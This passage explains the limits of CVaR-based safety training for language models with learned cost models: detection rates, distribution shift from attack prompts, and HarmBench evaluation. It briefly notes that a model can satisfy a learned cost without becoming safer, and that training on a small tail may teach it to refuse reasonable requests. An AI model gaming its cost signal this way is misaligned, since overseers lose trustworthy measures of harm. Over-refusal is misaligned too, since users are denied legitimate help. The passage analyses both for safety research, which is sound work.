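A low tail cost is evidence of low harm only if the cost model assigns high costs to harmful responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the "gold reward", which represents what people want, from the learned "proxy reward". The same distinction applies to costs.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, the cost model for all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of responses as harmful or harmless and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. Suppose a cost model misses 14% of harmful responses. If 100 responses in 1,000 are harmful and training removes all those that the cost model detects, 14 remain. These have low measured costs, so they are outside the measured tail, and changing α will not reveal them to the developer.

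The cost model also badly overestimates the cost of some harmless responses, which puts them among the responses with the highest measured costs. Training on a small tail gives these errors extra influence and may teach the language model to refuse reasonable requests.

A cost model would not measure the amount of harm even if it agreed with every annotator. It learns which of two responses is more harmful and whether each is safe, but not whether one does twice or a thousand times as much harm as the other. The CVaR computed from it is therefore an average of scores, and a developer cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect from the worst 5% of responses.

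Unfamiliar prompts make safety harder to judge. In Dai and colleagues' work, safety classification accuracy fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, when the data began to include prompts from deliberate attacks. Other parts of the data also changed, but the drop suggests that accuracy on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to accuracy on hostile ones.

The dual form of CVaR implies that a tail limit over all prompts and responses at α = 0.05 still bounds the average cost after a change in prompts, as long as no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common. The guarantee does not cover a successful attack that makes up one prompt in a million in the training data and one in a thousand after users share it, because it has become a thousand times as common. The limit also offers no protection against an attack that was absent from the data, just as CVaR could not protect the rover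 from a cliff missing from its map.

Tests that do not rely on the training cost model are therefore more informative. Chittepu and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RAD with CVaR weights won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, a difference within the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst quantiles had a clearer advantage, winning 30.4% and losing 20.7%. But the judge only chose the less harmful of two responses, so these figures do not show whether the worst responses improved.

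Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge, and its verdicts broadly matched their main results. They still recommend human evaluation, because a model can learn to satisfy a learned cost without becoming safer. Dai and colleagues' human labels are the strongest evidence of reduced harm in these experiments, although they cover only single replies. Scoring one finished response would not be enough for an assistant that acts over many steps, because harm can accumulate and the assistant's actions have uncertain results.
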